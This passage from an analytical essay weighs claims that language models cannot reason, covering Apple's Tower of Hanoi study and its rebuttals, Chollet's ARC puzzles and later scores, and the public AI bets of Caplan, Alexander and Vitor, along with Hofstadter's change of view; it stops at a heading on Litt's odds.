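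Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of tokens. At ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 is enough for 12 disks but not for 13, so the models could not have given a correct answer for the largest towers in the original paper. Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks. But the models' accuracy had collapsed at about eight disks, where the list of moves takes only 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledged in a revised version that the collapse comes well before the limit. His first version had put the limit at six or seven disks because he assumed that the models had to rewrite the whole list at every step, and readers pointed out that they don't.

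Lawsen's remaining explanation was that the models chose to stop. Someone who repeated the Hanoi test had posted an answer in which the model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with "very high accuracy", although he ran too few trials for a proper statistical test. Apple's researchers hadn't denied that models could produce the method, and replied that they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself. They compared the objection to a student's complaint about doing integrals by hand when software can do them. Marcus had already noted that programs for the puzzle are all over the web, which makes writing one a weak test of reasoning.

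Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether length was the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three disks to ten, and Gemini still began to fail at about eight. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and from four disks on they often moved disks back and forth without finishing. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a retest of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on up to eight disks, in which no answers were cut short.

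Models may well have declined to list thousands of moves for the tallest towers, but models of that period did fail at eight disks, though not in every case. When a computing magazine republished *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, one reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved eight disks, and another that a chatbot had solved nine. Neither reader said how often this worked, and the models may have written code to solve the puzzle.

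Sinha and colleagues best describe what went wrong. They gave models the plan and the knowledge that a long task required, so the models only had to carry it out, and found that accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. They concluded that such failures come from mistakes in execution, not from an inability to reason. Even if keeping track of one's place counts as reasoning, their explanation implies that a model should do much better when something else keeps track for it. The phrase "fundamental barriers" doesn't imply this.

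### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at the company Cognizant and the University of Texas published *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and gave it no tools.

Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model answered with the next move and the new position, which ordinary software passed to the next call. The model never saw the thousands of moves before the last one, so it couldn't lose its place among them or build on its earlier mistakes. In this setup, its error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks, whereas Claude's had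 risen when it wrote the whole list of moves in one answer.

A steady error rate isn't enough for a million moves, as the table shows. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all agree, the right move wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). They set k to 3. With one wrong vote in 1,000, the wrong move wins about once in a billion, and the chance of finishing the puzzle rises from practically zero to 99.9%. The software also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because confused answers tended to have these faults.

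The method works only if the mistakes are fairly independent, the same assumption behind LeCun's pessimistic formula for language models. If the model made the same mistake every time it saw a particular position, voting would select that mistake. In a trial run on 10,000 positions, the model never got the same one wrong twice. In the full run a few positions were harder, and one took 18 rounds of votes.

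None of this contradicts a claim about a single model writing a single answer. Meyerson and colleagues themselves describe the problem as "not solvable by a monolithic single-agent system". They also supplied the strategy, so their result doesn't show whether the model could have found it. But the result counts against Mirzadeh's reading of the algorithm test, because a model weaker than those in Apple's study followed a written procedure almost perfectly when each answer required applying it only once.

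Whether the result contradicts LeCun depends on what counts as "a major redesign". The model was an ordinary auto-regressive one that nobody had retrained for the puzzle, and all the changes were in the software around it. If splitting up a task and taking a vote is a major redesign, then his exemption covers most of the products companies now build on language models, and the claim that such models are doomed has little practical meaning. LeCun has not narrowed the claim. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated it in September 2025, a year after reasoning models appeared.

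### Newer models and a missing rerun

In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong". He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". Apple did not make its researchers available to the magazine.

Even if Bubeck is right about the quirk, Apple's researchers correctly reported that certain models failed. His explanation would refute their suggestion of a fundamental barrier, because a barrier that disappears with better training isn't fundamental. But Quanta Magazine prints no scores to support his statement, and he works for the company that sells the models.

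The closest thing to a rerun covers models up to, but not including, the ones he named. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Three of the puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, were among the four Apple used. They again found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%, and that writing more didn't reliably help.

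Utsho and colleagues take a sharp drop in accuracy as a sign that models match patterns, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. This doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, because their own formula for the chance of success implies that even a solver that makes only occasional mistakes would fail suddenly as the tower grows. To tell why a model fails, they would need to report how its error rate per move changes with the size of the tower. A constant rate would suggest occasional mistakes, while a rising rate, like Claude's in 2025, would suggest that the model loses track.

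No one appears to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model. Bubeck said it "would be interesting to revisit those results". A rerun would take little work or computing, since Apple's paper includes its prompts and a solution for ten disks is only about 10,000 tokens long.

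## Chollet's grid puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Unlike Apple's puzzles, which kept the same rules and grew in size, ARC's puzzles stay small and each has its own rule. Language models scored close to zero on them for years, and Chollet argued that making the models bigger would not make them more intelligent. When OpenAI's o3 did well in December 2024, he called it a breakthrough but described o3 as a different sort of system from the ones he had criticised.

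### A task with three rows

An ARC task shows a few pairs of grids, each before and after the same kind of change, and then a test grid with no "after" grid. The solver must work out the rule and produce the missing grid. Models usually receive the colours as digits. The task below works like one from the public set that *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes. In it, 0 is an empty cell and 5 is grey.

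| Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 5 | 3 3 3 | 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 | 0 5 0 |
| 0 5 0 | 4 4 4 | 0 0 5 | 3 3 3 | 5 0 0 |
| 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 | 0 5 0 | 4 4 4 | 5 0 0 |

Every input row has one grey cell, and its position sets the colour of the whole output row: 2 for left, 4 for middle and 3 for right. The answer is therefore a row of 4s above two rows of 2s. The first example leaves open whether the colour depends on the row number, and the second shows that it doesn't. A random guess would almost certainly fail, because every cell must be right and there are a billion ways to fill a three-by-three grid with ten colours.

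This task has only 27 possible inputs, so a program could memorise all the answers, but that would not help with the next task, which might involve removing the top object in a pile. Chollet also published only 800 of his 1,000 tasks and held back the rest for testing. He tried to make the tasks depend only on ideas people have very early in life, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so having read the whole web should be little advantage. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns a new skill from limited experience, so a high score on a skill the system has practised is very little evidence of intelligence.

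### What Chollet claimed before o3

Chollet and Mike Knoop announced a $1 million prize for solving ARC, by then called ARC-AGI, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Chollet said of people who were impressed by language models, "They're confusing skill and intelligence." He compared the models to a database of memorised programs and said that if you enlarge the database, "you are not increasing the intelligence of the system one bit" (machine transcript in Glasp's *Francois Chollet*, 2024).

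The podcast episode's two titles make its claim sound like two different ones. The original title included a prediction, "LLMs won't lead to AGI". The episode was later renamed *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, which describes an existing failure.

Chollet himself claimed only that the puzzles were impossible for models that retrieve what they have learned and don't search for anything new. He didn't think they were beyond all AI, since he put up a prize for solving them. He had already recommended combining neural networks with program search, in which a computer tries out many short programs until one turns every example input into its output. Because his claim was about intelligence rather than a score, he could have explained away a good score by a bigger GPT-4, but he had designed ARC to make a good score hard to explain away.

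The scores at the time mostly supported him. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Systems that did some work on each new task did much better. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports at most 32% for o1 and 53% for a system by Jeremy Berman, which combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an evolutionary search and a program that ran code. The best entry in the 2024 contest scored about 54% with a language model that kept training during the test.

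According to Chollet, simple trial and error with small programs had scored up to 50% on ARC years earlier. This supports his view that the models lacked search, but it also counts against ARC as a measure of intelligence. If a program can solve half the tasks by trying everything, a score of 50% doesn't show much ability to learn.

### Six attempts or a thousand

Chollet reported the new results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, which runs the contest, had tested o3 on 400 public tasks and 100 unpublished "semi-private" ones, at two computing budgets that OpenAI chose.

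| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

With the larger budget, o3 solved about 12 more of the 100 semi-private tasks for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional task. These costs are rough, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3 and ARC Prize later recalculated them from the prices of other models. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives an early figure of $6,677 for the smaller-budget run on all 400 public tasks, or about $17 each.

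ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task, so o3 cost more than a person even at the smaller budget. It was also more accurate than the average person, who got 64% on the public evaluation tasks in a separate study. Chollet wrote only that o3 was "arguably approaching human-level performance". Whether o3 had reached human level depends on which people it is compared with, since he expected a smart person to score over 95% on the next version of the test.

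OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. This was fair, because the tasks exist for that purpose and contestants train on them too. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over GPT-4o's 5% came from better reasoning and how much from practice with grids. This is hard to find out now, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested, as OpenAI confirmed at the time.

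### Chollet's concession and its limits

Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" and said it wasn't just brute force. He conceded that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which was the ability he had said language models lacked. He also told readers that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3".

He didn't say that he had been wrong about language models. In his account, a plain model fetches a stored program and applies it, while o3 combines stored pieces into a new program for each task. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. This protects the old claim much as Kambhampati's distinction between large language models and large reasoning models does. Chollet had a fair basis for his distinction, since he had recommended program search before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o3's scores. Later evidence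 mostly supports him too, because models that answer without reasoning first were still doing poorly on the original ARC tasks in March 2026.

Chollet's denial that o3 was AGI was consistent with his earlier position. He said he had repeated "dozens of times this year" that passing ARC would not prove a system was AGI, though a test with AGI in its name and a $1 million prize was likely to give people that idea. He pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, and asked others to study the roughly 9% of public tasks that it had not solved even with the larger budget. The harder test, ARC-AGI-2, had been in preparation since 2022, so it was not a response to o3.

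### Whether o3 was searching

The weakest part of Chollet's account is his description of how o3 works, which he acknowledged was speculation. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while a second model judges which ones look promising, perhaps rather like the way AlphaZero, a game-playing program, searches a tree of moves. OpenAI has not published the design.

Chollet thought a search of this kind explained why a single task could take tens of millions of tokens, but his own table suggests a simpler explanation. At both budgets, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt (335,000 divided by 6 at the smaller budget, and 57 million divided by 1,024 at the larger). The extra money paid for more attempts of the same length, as one would expect if o3 wrote many separate answers and something then chose among them. A tree search could also produce these totals, but it isn't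 needed to explain them.

An attempt of 56,000 tokens is easily long enough to try a rule, find that it fails on the second example, and try another. If that counts as search, o3 very probably searched, but it would have done so by writing one token after another, as any language model with a chain of thought can. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI described the company's later reasoning models to Quanta Magazine in roughly these terms, saying that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

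Open models also show that an elaborate search isn't necessary for this kind of puzzle. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models 1,600 new tasks in the style of ARC. Qwen3.5-27B, which just writes a chain of thought and then an answer, got 63% of the test grids right. These tasks are probably easier than Chollet's, so the result doesn't establish what o3 did. But it suggests that the important change was training models to reason at length, and that calling o3's method "program search" makes o3 sound less like a language model than it may have been.

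### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

Chollet forecast in the same post that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30%, even at the larger budget. The winner of the 2025 contest scored only 24% on the new set. But by that December, the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2 and its own software, for under $8 a task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks in the 2026 contest, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

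One of this year's contest systems works much as Chollet had recommended. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder 2026) describes agents that write programs for each task, run them and revise the results. The agents scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Chollet complained in 2024 that o3's "programs" were only sentences that no computer could run. A computer can run these agents' programs, but a language model writes them, so the system also shows how far such a model can get when it can check its work.

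ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

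The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The difference in scores is still large. Faisal's December figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and for Gemini 4 Argon they are 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2%. It is reasonable to credit the model with the higher score, because the adapter gives it no information about the games and a person playing them would be allowed to remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

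ARC Prize also admitted that it had been wrong to expect, before the launch, that AI would need many more actions than people to learn a game, even when it won. It had about 500 members of the public play the games. On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median among the people who finished that level. ARC Prize, whose post Chollet reviewed, called this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but again said that it was not claiming AGI.

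The first ARC set lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. Chollet deserves credit for building these tests, because Marcus's critics had asked in vain for a benchmark that language models would keep failing. In a 2024 post, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He doesn't say when he expects this, either in that post or in the one on GPT-6 Astra.

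ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, which most people don't find easy. A low score will count against AGI by Chollet's criterion only if ordinary people can do the tasks.

### Right answers from odd rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked whether models that solve such puzzles have grasped the ideas behind them. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 grids and asked for the rule as well as the answer. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

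In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the colour codes that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of which digits happened to stand for which colours, so recolouring the row could make the rule fail.

o3 got 76% of the grids right when it could also run code, slightly more than the 73% that people had managed in an earlier study. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. Only part of this was due to shortcuts. For o3, 21% of correct answers came with a rule that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and 6% with a rule that didn't fit them.

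The comparison with people is inexact. The researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers, and leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%. People also saw coloured pictures, whereas the models saw digits, which lend themselves to rules about sorting and counting. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to read digits, and nobody has tested this. The models' stated rules matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but a model may still have used a different rule from the one it stated.

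When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, their scores instead understated how well they could find the rules. o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%.

The same group also ran a test that doesn't rely on what models say about themselves. The researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle the same. GPT-5.2's score on the original ARC tasks fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The group concluded that the model had become too used to the digits, although the symbols may also be harder for it to read. The model still solved more than four-fifths as many of the original tasks as before, which it could not have done by relying on the digits alone.

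Mondorf and colleagues' new tasks have ten test grids each, so a wrong rule is less likely to pass by luck. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%. That is unreliable, but it is far above the 1% or so (0.63^10) expected if the model's 63% accuracy were spread evenly over all the tasks. The model had evidently found a rule that worked for some tasks and not for others. Mondorf and colleagues also found that tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring, tended to produce similar activity inside the model, though they haven't shown that the model uses this activity to find the answer.

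In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues asked five newer models to use each rule in other ways, for instance by writing it as a program, repairing a faulty example or working backwards from the output. The share of tasks on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary score. Part of that drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model that passes each test 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time. But on 50 new tasks that the group wrote by hand, the models passed all five only 1% to 8% of the time. The five-pass requirement can't explain rates that low unless the models were also failing many of the individual tests.

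Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems. Her group's results are a good reason not to treat an ARC score as proof of humanlike abstraction, but they give less support to Chollet's picture of a language model as a database. Claude's rule about the second-smallest colour code was strange, but Claude is very unlikely to have memorised it. Claude had apparently made up a new rule to fit examples it had just seen, which Chollet said a language model could not do.

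## Bets and public concessions

The economist Bryan Caplan, the blog commenter Vitor and the mathematician Daniel Litt each bet a named opponent that AI would not do a particular task by a set date. Chollet helped launch a prize for solving his puzzles, but never bet that nobody would win it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made no bet either, but said in 2023 that his core beliefs about AI were collapsing.

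None of them said that a language model would never do a named task. The three bets were forecasts with deadlines, although Vitor's reasoning came close to a claim of impossibility. Hofstadter reported GPT-3's failures on his questions. The bets are still useful for comparison because the bettors had to write down in advance what would count as success.

### Caplan's midterm

Alex Tabarrok, Caplan's colleague at George Mason University, had assured him that existing AIs could already beat most of their economics students, so Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, he wrote that he had expected a C-, his usual grade for students who repeat slogans without understanding them. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

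Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, thought models would soon do much better. Caplan published the terms of their bet in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which could take each exam only once. Barnett would win $500 if it got at least five As, with an A- counting as an A. Caplan would grade the exams, but Barnett could appeal to Tabarrok, who could throw out an exam and replace it with an older one.

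Caplan's argument was about new technologies in general. He estimated that at least 95% of them grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he saw no strong reason to treat AI as an exception. One reader replied that anyone who reasons like this will be right 95% of the time and "miss every transformative technology until it's too obvious to ignore". That objection is fair. A base rate is a sensible place to start, but Caplan made little use of what was known about language models in particular, such as how much they had improved since GPT-2.

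GPT-4 came out in March, and a reader called Collin Gray gave it the same midterm. It scored 73, above the 60 needed for an A, and would have had the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan printed all the answers with his marks in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. GPT-4 got 20 out of 20 on the two questions about what particular authors had argued, but only 21 out of 40 on the other four true-or-false questions. In one of those, its answer missed that licensing car mechanics would raise their wages by reducing supply. It did better on the two longer questions, with 32 out of 40. Another reader pointed out that the exam asks for "true" or "false" before the explanation, so GPT-4 had to answer before it could write out any reasoning.

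Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He first suspected that his blog post about the exam was in GPT-4's training data, but knowledgeable friends told him it wasn't. He then tried an exam from a course he had never taught before, so no earlier version existed. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote, "This is the real deal," and compared himself to doubting Thomas.

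Bryan Caplan still didn't concede his bet with Matthew Barnett in March, because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. This was a big change from his earlier view, as he said he would not have been surprised by an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. Barnett wins if the AI gets at least five As on six exams. If it has a 50% chance of an A on each exam, his chance of winning is 7/64, or about 11%. For his chance to be 85–90%, the AI needs roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

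Caplan admitted that his forecast had been badly wrong but kept Barnett's $500, as the terms allowed him to do until 2029. Barnett had paid in advance, so Caplan had a financial reason to wait, and he noted that inflation was eroding the value of what he would have to pay back. A reader on his blog, Bet On It, objected that the terms already allowed for expected inflation. They did, but that gave Caplan no reason to pay early.

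### A fox wearing lipstick

Vitor's bet was about DALL-E 2, OpenAI's program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When Scott Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it produced most of the parts but arranged them wrongly. This is a failure of compositionality, the ability to work out a whole from its parts and the relations between them. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such problems, and expected them to go away "with a few months of future research".

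Vitor replied that "truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me", meaning as hard as building an AI with all of a person's mental abilities. He argued that DALL-E couldn't understand descriptions that require "an actual internal world model". His argument has the same form as LeCun's, but he hedged with "seems", and "truly" would let him reject any particular success as not a true solution.

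The bet removed most of that vagueness. As Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* sets out, the best image model available on 1 June 2025 would get five prompts:

- a stained-glass picture set in a library, where a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child in a desert riding a llama with a bell on its tail
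- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was "correct in every particular". If the bettors disagreed, Gwern would decide.

This was a low bar despite the strict wording. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that three good pictures out of 50 could be enough. If a model draws each scene correctly with probability q, it passes a prompt with probability 1 − (1 − q)^10, which is 50% when q is 6.7%. So a model that was right about one time in 15 would have had an even chance of winning the bet for Alexander.

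Alexander declared victory after three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not generate people, so he had asked for robots instead. Readers objected that the pictures were still wrong, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked his staff to grade them. They accepted only the picture of the cat. They said the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the robot didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

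The table shows the main attempts. The 2024 scores for DALL-E 3 come from Surge AI's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, and most of the others come from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

| Date | Model | Graded by | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
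| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5 |

Much of the disagreement was about small details. Only two of DALL-E 3's ten pictures passed the farmer prompt, mainly because most of the basketballs looked orange instead of red. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave that model four out of five, one more than Alexander did. There was much less to argue about with GPT-4o, because it got every scene right on the first try. Gwern ruled that Alexander had "clearly won", and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

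Vitor conceded but complained about Alexander's behaviour. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander apologised for slightly changing the terms, claiming victory, retracting the claim and claiming victory again, all without consulting Vitor. That apology seems to conflict with his victory post, which had said that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for people.

Alexander won the bet, but his own forecast of a few months was also wrong, at least by Surge AI's grading. Many other people's forecasts were wrong too. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023 at 90%, according to *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), but no model did.

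### What Alexander had won

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but said he had thought it "a stupid bet" from the start, because a model can memorise anything and engineers can train it on any known problem. He objected most to Alexander's opening sentence, which said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus was right about that sentence, because five prompts can show great improvement in a model, but not mastery.

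Marcus was less convincing about memorisation. Alexander said that GPT-4o did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty, and Marcus himself reported that it got one of his own prompts right, a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. That picture is better evidence against Vitor's argument than the fox with lipstick, because Marcus made up the scene and had no wish to see the model succeed.

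When Marcus asked GPT-4o for a more complex scene of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, it got details wrong four times in a row. Alexander had found the same weakness. He asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key, and the result wasn't quite right. He suggested that the model was like a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove this.

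The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the model runs out of something like working memory, its accuracy should fall as the number of details grows, and drawing the picture in stages should help. If it can't combine parts at all, it should also fail on short prompts that describe unfamiliar combinations, but GPT-4o succeeded on several of those. Marcus offered Alexander another bet, predicting that critics would still find counterexamples easily in late 2027 "because of limitations inherent in LLMs". But he didn't say how many attempts a critic could make, so the offer had the same weakness as his 2022 bet about GPT-4.

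### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

Hofstadter is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. In June 2022, he and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 absurd questions, and he published its answers in The Economist. They asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 answered 13 October 2017. It also said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast.

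In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers to absurd questions "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He concluded that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes". But he accepted that networks which also saw, heard and acted might eventually recognise absurd questions. He thought that consciousness was at least decades away, but added, "please don't hold me to this".

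A programmer who goes by rictic soon showed that GPT-3 could reject nonsense questions when instructed to. Willison's *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* reprints the instruction, which was to answer questions about real events and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. The phrase came from an earlier prompt by Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, which also included two examples of nonsense questions (*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*).

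Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) tested this with about 25 questions and reported every answer. He also let GPT-3 answer "I don't know", so that it could distinguish meaningless questions from hard ones. It rightly rejected a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. But it also rejected an odd but meaningful question, answering "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and it answered "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable. His result partly supports both sides, since GPT-3 had some ability to recognise nonsense but often mistook unfamiliar questions for it.

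A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* gave the best defence of Hofstadter, arguing that a model should start by assuming a question makes sense because people rarely ask nonsense ones. Suppose the model starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a question is nonsense and should say so only when it is 80% sure. It then needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely if the question is nonsense as if it isn't. Now suppose the prompt warns that some questions will be nonsense, which raises the starting chance to one in three. Evidence only eight times as likely is then enough. The model might get that much from an unusual pair of words, such as "transport" and "Egypt", without understanding anything about bridges or countries.

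The commenter's starting figures were guesses, but the argument explains why both sides found their demonstrations convincing. Hofstadter showed that GPT-3 would not challenge an absurd question unless warned. The prompt showed that GPT-3 could partly distinguish sense from nonsense, which counts against his inference that it had no concepts. One of his questions, about the record for walking across the English Channel, wasn't nonsense. Another commenter recalled that an asylum seeker had walked through the tunnel in about 11 hours.

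After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, a commenter in the same discussion reported that it handled the questions properly without any special prompt. The questions may have been in its training data. OpenAI had also trained it on human ratings of answers, which could teach a model to challenge a question instead of simply answering it. If the ratings were the reason, GPT-3 may have failed more because it tended to accept questions as posed than because it lacked concepts.

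### "Core beliefs" in 2023

A year after the essay, Hofstadter gave an interview that Kim published as *Doug Hofstadter*. He said that "everything that I used to believe was the case is being overturned", and that it is traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had grown up with computers that stopped working after a single typing error, and had expected nothing to come close to a human mind for hundreds of years. Now he thought systems far more intelligent than people might arrive in five years, or 20, or at some time he couldn't guess. He found this terrifying and said he thought about it every day.

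He also explained why he had changed his mind about meaning. He argued that when a system's words consistently match things in the world over a long time, people come to accept that the words mean something. He saw this happening with ChatGPT, and said he therefore had to start assigning meaning to its symbols. He added that meaning implies ideas, and that ideas imply thinking and some degree of consciousness. In 2022 he had said that GPT-3 had no concepts, but he now called the view that everything such systems produce is inherently meaningless "misleading and misled".

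This is a much larger concession than anyone was asking of him, but he wasn't replying to rictic and didn't mention his own nonsense questions in the interview. He talked about chess, Go, translation and poetry, and said he was completely surprised that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He "would never have thought" it possible, he said, and "that just shows that I'm naive."

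Hofstadter's change of mind was probably less sudden than it looked. He had been voicing similar worries in private since at least 2014, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the forum post that drew attention to the interview. His essay in The Economist may therefore have sounded more confident than he was.

Hofstadter continued to criticise the models. That summer, The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quoted him as saying that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities. This doesn't contradict the interview, because a system can have ideas and still be wrong. In the interview itself, he described how ChatGPT gave a supposed proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4.

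### Litt's odds

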